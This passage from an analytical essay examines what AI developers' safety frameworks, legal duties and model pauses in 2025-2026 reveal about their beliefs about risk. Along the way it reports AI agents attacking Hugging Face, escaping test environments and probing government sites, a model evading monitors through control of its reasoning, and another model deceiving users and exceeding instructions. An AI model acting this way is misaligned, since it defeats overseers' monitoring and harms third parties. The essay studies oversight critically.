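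The type of business also affected scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Some companies lost points on the security of model weights although they largely did not develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The gap may reflect concern about dangerous models, but companies that build the most capable models also have larger safety teams and face more questions from the public.

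Small differences in the scores mean even less, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. The study also could not show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 published their models' capabilities, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good marketing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories themselves report what they would have done otherwise, along with evidence that outsiders can verify.

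### What the law makes binding

Some laws now attach legal consequences to safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their published frameworks every year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify such risks, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

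Under Senate Bill 53, a developer that doesn't follow its published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, but it may make a material change to the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law thus raises the penalty for a secret breach, while a developer that revises openly faces little more than the embarrassment of explaining the change. A statutory framework is therefore still a revisable commitment, as in the earlier models.

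The law may do more to keep developers' statements honest than to hold them to their promises. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. This creates a lying cost, as in Kartik's model, which applies to what a developer reports now, whether or not it later changes its plans. The size of that cost depends on how actively the state investigates. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

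The European Union's AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies contain. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, with a margin in case safeguards fail, and to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

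Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company whose quarterly revenue stayed at Anthropic's level in the third quarter of 2026 for a full year could be fined about $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A demanding promise to European regulators would therefore be much better evidence of concern about risk than the same promise made in California.

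### Who signed the European Code

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

Since most leading Western developers signed, Meta's refusal may be more informative than any of the signatures. Meta may have objected only to the copyright rules, which are unrelated to catastrophe, but it could then have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. That it didn't suggests Meta considered the safety duties too burdensome for the danger involved. However, the Act binds Meta whether it signs or not. By refusing, Meta accepted closer questioning from regulators and kept the freedom to show compliance in its own way, which a company might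 prefer if it simply distrusted the regulators.

The companies' later conduct is another reason not to read much into the signatures. By June 2026, Mistral had not published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F in that category. They gave xAI a D and Meta a C-. The reviewers therefore rated Meta's framework, although Meta had refused to sign, above those of two companies that had accepted the safety chapter. These grades predate August 2026, when European regulators gained the power to enforce the rules, so signatories had not yet had to prove much about their compliance.

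### One document for the law and another for everything else

Gallagher took Anthropic's separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework as a sign that the company was minimising its legal commitments. The Future of Life Institute compared the framework with Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework uses the legal scale of harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and applies mainly to models that Anthropic offers to outsiders. The policy deals with the most extreme risks, such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic has therefore put its promises about the worst outcomes in the voluntary policy, which is easier to change.

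The separation makes those promises easier to revise. If Anthropic had placed its old promise to pause in the compliance framework, ignoring the promise would have risked a fine, and dropping it would have required a published justification. The justification requirement would have changed little, since Anthropic gave detailed reasons anyway when it dropped the promise in February 2026. The risk of a fine might have mattered more, because it would have prevented the company from keeping the text while quietly interpreting it more loosely.

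In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic divides its documents in the same way. Because the two competitors made the same choice, an outsider can infer little from it about what either believes, including whether Anthropic expected to keep its strictest promises or at least wanted to be free not to. The strongest rival explanation is legal advice, since a law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises gives every company a reason to promise less in the document the law covers.

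For the same reason, a developer would stand out if it moved a promise to hold back dangerous models from its voluntary policy into its legal one. It would be accepting a risk that its lawyers had probably advised against and that no competitor had taken. A developer that wasn't worried might still do this if it thought the promise would never apply, so the evidence of worry would be strongest for a promise that was likely to apply soon.

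### Going beyond what the law requires

A safety duty that applies to every developer removes a choice that could have shown outsiders how worried each one is. Suppose that, without any law, a worried developer would spend 25 units on safety and an unworried one would spend 4. If the law sets a minimum, each spends the minimum or what it would have spent anyway, whichever is higher.

| Legal minimum | Worried developer spends | Unworried developer spends | Difference |
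|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the law requires a minimum of 10, an outsider can learn less from total spending than it seems, because a developer has to spend the first 10 whatever it believes. The worried developer can still be identified by the extra 15 it spends. A minimum of 30 makes both developers safer, but an outsider can no longer tell them apart by their spending. Outsiders should therefore subtract the legally required amount before drawing conclusions, and expect to have less left to interpret as the law becomes stricter.

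A developer may exceed the local minimum because a stricter one applies elsewhere. If Europe required 25, both developers might spend 25 everywhere to avoid running two systems, and the unworried one would appear to be choosing to spend more than California requires. Large customers can impose minimums too, and a company may exceed current rules because it expects stricter ones.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on its premises and talk to its employees. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This access goes well beyond a promise to hire an auditor, and makes it harder for a developer to weaken a promise by interpreting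 it in its own favour. The arrangement suggests that OpenAI wanted, or was at least willing to accept, an independent view of the danger.

OpenAI announced the programme seven weeks after signing the White House pledge and about six weeks before the deadline for hiring an auditor. By then, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the company was facing a class-action lawsuit over the incident. Even a developer with little concern about catastrophe could have announced such a programme to repair its reputation. The announcement would have been better evidence of OpenAI's beliefs if it had come before the attack, when fewer people were asking for such a programme.

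## What AI developers did when keeping a promise was costly

In May 2025, Anthropic concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections in that situation, so the company activated its ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic kept selling its models, so the burden was mostly extra work and unhappy customers. As Karnofsky later described, teams across the company had to add filters for weapons-related requests to the systems that run the models, keep the filters up to date, and make sure that partners offering the models used the filters too. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who could have an exemption. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

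More than nine months after the activation, he wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The rule applied whenever the company could not show that the risk was low, so a developer that put the chance of serious harm at 5% and one that put it at 50% might both have had to act. The activation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders thought the danger was great, but better evidence that they would accept a moderate burden because of a danger they were unsure about.

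Anthropic kept its promise to apply ASL-3, but in the same month it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company may have been correcting an unrealistic standard or lowering one that it was about to miss.

OpenAI faced a smaller test that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman postponed a model a week before its planned release because his team needed more time to check "high-risk areas". Anyone would have been able to download the model's weights, and the head of research, Aidan Clark, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw them afterwards. Even a developer that thinks harm is unlikely has a reason to wait when it cannot undo a mistake. OpenAI also had little revenue to lose from delaying a model it planned to give away.

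### Limited access to Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Two months later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its new policy still promised a delay if no rival would soon have a comparable model, but outsiders could not easily tell whether that condition was met. In June, Anthropic released a safer version to the public. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

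Anthropic's decision to give the model only to selected organisations is better evidence that it worried about misuse than that it worried about losing control of the model. Restricting access makes it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but does less to prevent the model from acting against its instructions, which it could do at a trusted company too.

A shortage of computing power could also explain a limited launch. If a model is expensive to run and chips are scarce, a company may prefer a few large customers to millions of small ones, and may cite safety as the reason because it sounds better. The June version is some evidence against this, because adding safeguards does not make a model cheaper to run. But Anthropic could have obtained more chips between April and June.

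Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. Kobie (2026) recalls in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019, saying it was too dangerous, and later launched ChatGPT. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has accused Anthropic of using safety to market itself, although she was discussing the company's promises, not Mythos.

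### Withdrawals that the government ordered

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A developer would obey such an order whether or not it was worried about risk, so the withdrawal shows what officials feared but not what Anthropic believed. The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic could have kept them off the market for longer, so their return is better evidence of its beliefs and suggests that it thought the risk was low enough to justify selling them.

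OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also had a restricted launch. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI sent the White House a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they could not explain how officials decided. The company planned to add more customers the following week. A customer who could not buy GPT-5.6 might have thought OpenAI was being careful, but the company was trying to sell the model more widely.

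An order can also influence developers that never receive one. Suppose half of all developers are worried. Without government pressure, 80% of the worried ones and 20% of the unworried ones would hold back a certain model. Now suppose half of the developers that would have released it expect an order and hold the model back first, to avoid the embarrassment.

| | Worried developers that hold back | Unworried developers that hold back | Chance that a developer holding back is worried |
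|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Some expect an order | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The government orders it | 100% | 100% | 50% |

After June, every developer of advanced models knew that the government could order a model withdrawn. Since then, a developer's voluntary decision to hold back a model has been weaker evidence of its beliefs about risk than the same decision would have been a year earlier. The more likely the developer thought an order was, the weaker the evidence. When OpenAI slowed its next model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. That makes a direct order unlikely, but OpenAI may still have acted partly to avoid one.

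### Astra and the pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 came after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company learned of the attack a week after it happened.

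OpenAI also had a more capable model, Astra, which played no part in the attack. On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

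On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described the burden in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and a significant number of other tasks were waiting to move to more secure systems. It had also begun to monitor far more of its internal work, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves room for about 17% less work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them.

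The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Because OpenAI made both judgements at once, its promise to halt the development of a Critical model never stopped the whole project. But the company had tightened its controls 25 days before the formal declaration, although it could have waited until it was certain.

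OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and gave its reasons in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was harder to trick into harmful tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also monitored Astra's use of tools after release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company admitted one important step backwards, which was that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

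The tests that OpenAI relied on were not conclusive. At the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Astra often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, so the finding may overstate how often it would carry out such attacks elsewhere. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that Astra was its best-behaved model and still been wrong.

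### Why OpenAI slowed down

The attack on Hugging Face explains the two-week pause, since OpenAI gave that reason. But an accident can change a developer's conduct either by raising the developer's estimate of the danger or only by making another accident more embarrassing. OpenAI's measures fit the first explanation slightly better, because they covered internal work that outsiders would never have seen. They would also make sense if OpenAI feared another leak from its systems, whatever it thought about larger disasters.

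The finding about Astra is better evidence of belief because it came from private tests. OpenAI could have rated Astra only High, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, was more doubtful. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, so the caution came late. By then, hiding the result would also have been riskier, since another accident involving Astra might have exposed it.

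OpenAI also had commercial reasons to announce the finding. According to Forlini, it regards sales of AI for defence against hackers as a crucial source of revenue, and a model with Critical abilities appeals to those customers. At Astra's launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The delay may have added to the excitement. But publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the paused training, which used up weeks of research time.

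Political pressure is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of computing power, because a company trying to save chips would not choose safeguards that use so many of them. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time.

OpenAI may also have slowed down to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was legitimately trying to avoid releasing badly behaved models, but also that more researchers would leave if it didn't pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, the pause partly reflects what OpenAI's researchers believed, even if its executives were less worried. Helen Toner,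 a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible model for other companies.

Four days before OpenAI published its account of the pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but the company blamed a mistake in setting up the tests and trusted its safeguards. The two companies could have agreed about how dangerous an uncontrolled model would be and disagreed about how well they could control their own, so their different decisions do not show that OpenAI was more worried about AI in general.

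By 10 August, OpenAI was saying that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It had not yet finished testing the model or its new protections. Either it was confident that it would find adequate safeguards, or it had decided to release Astra before it knew whether it had them. In both cases, it expected to delay the release rather than cancel it. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks".

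### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Because the pause came so soon after the disclosure, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was responding to the risk from its models and how much to bad publicity.

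Three days later, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them. She was describing the model's behaviour in alignment tests, not a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so outsiders could not compare the standard OpenAI applied with a published promise.

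OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual event for developers, and Jackson writes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But the company had other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar (2026) describes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI also kept the underlying model to build later versions, so it gave up one upgrade but kept the investment behind it. By December it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

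Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI was only trying to excite investors and the public. He disagreed, partly because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and partly because investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The second reason is a good one because a company does not gain by frightening the people it wants to impress, although OpenAI might have judged their reaction differently.

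A more convincing alternative explanation is that the model was not good enough to sell. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports what it has done or uses their accounts without permission. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and preventing it from giving up too easily, which affects product quality as well as safety. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, so it had a legal reason to avoid releasing a model that might exceed its instructions.

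A comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, supports this explanation. OpenAI released that model despite its greater ability to evade monitors, a safety problem that most customers would never notice, but cancelled GPT-6.1, which had faults that customers would notice. Cancelling a model that was pleasant to use but hard to monitor would have been much stronger evidence that the company feared a serious loss of control. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor in other safety tests, while GPT-6.1 had become worse.

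Government pressure could also have affected the decision, but it was mixed. In the week before the cancellation, President Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to fear that the White House would punish it for moving quickly. But within days of the cancellation, OpenAI signed the White House's pledge on frontier AI at a meeting where a recent example of restraint would have been useful.

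### Anthropic's pause in November

In the most recent hold, Anthropic decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models. No promise appears to have required the pause, and the company had argued in August that it did not need to stop. Unlike OpenAI's training pauses, this decision has some support from private testimony, because Axios reported that same month that employees had doubts about the strongest internal models.

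Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a serious accident just before the sale would have been very damaging. A company in that position might delay a model even if it thought an accident was unlikely. Anthropic can still sell its existing models during the pause, so its loss is small at first and grows as competitors release better ones. Its decision to keep or end the pause once a rival has taken a clear lead will therefore reveal more about its beliefs than the announcement did.

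### The cases outsiders do not see

These holds show that a developer may follow a revisable commitment even when doing so is burdensome. Outsiders can't tell from them how often this happens, because they learn mainly about the cases that developers declare.

Suppose a developer's models come close to a threshold ten times. Holding back would be easy for the business in four of those cases and hard in six. A faithful developer declares that all ten models crossed the threshold and holds back each time. A selective developer declares a crossing in the four easy cases and one of the hard ones, and finds reasons to conclude that the other five models fall short. Outsiders see a perfect record from both, because each developer held back every time it declared a crossing.

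The cost of each hold helps tell the two developers apart. Six of the faithful developer's ten holds are expensive, compared with one of the selective developer's five. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% chance that a developer is faithful, then learns of one of its holds. The chance rises to 75% if the hold was expensive and falls to 33% if it was cheap. A cheap hold counts against the developer here because a faithful developer's holds are more often expensive. The result would be weaker if most close calls were cheap to begin with.

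Developers kept their promises in the voluntary holds completed in 2025 and 2026, but those holds were fairly short. OpenAI's first training pause lasted two weeks, and Astra was some weeks late. The public waited about two months for a version of Mythos, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 within about two months of cancelling it. By contrast, Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's old requirements for its highest thresholds might have meant pausing for years, and Anthropic rewrote that promise before it applied. A worried developer that thought a long pause alone would be useless could have produced this record, and so could an unworried one that accepted short delays for the sake of its reputation.

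Outsiders have seen a few cases in which a developer might have declared that a safety commitment applied but did not. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, months before the company said so. OpenAI argued in February that ambiguous wording exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from some safeguards. Neither case proves bad faith, since honest assessors under pressure may also favor the convenient answer.

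The developer may not know about some cases either. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor all internal work in which its models used tools. A company that has not looked for a problem can sincerely report that it found none. Readers can learn little from such a report about how dangerous the company's models are, but they may learn something about how worried the company was, since a worried developer would have been more likely to look.

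Developers may also have held back models without announcing it. The public learned about GPT-6.1 because the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. Forlini reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders might never have heard of that model if the attack had not become public. A developer that wants to seem careful has a reason to publicise its holds, while one that is about to sell shares may prefer to describe them as ordinary changes of plan. Counting announced holds could therefore make a developer look more or less careful than it is. To correct the count, an outside reviewer would need a list of every model the company tested, including those it cleared and those it dropped.
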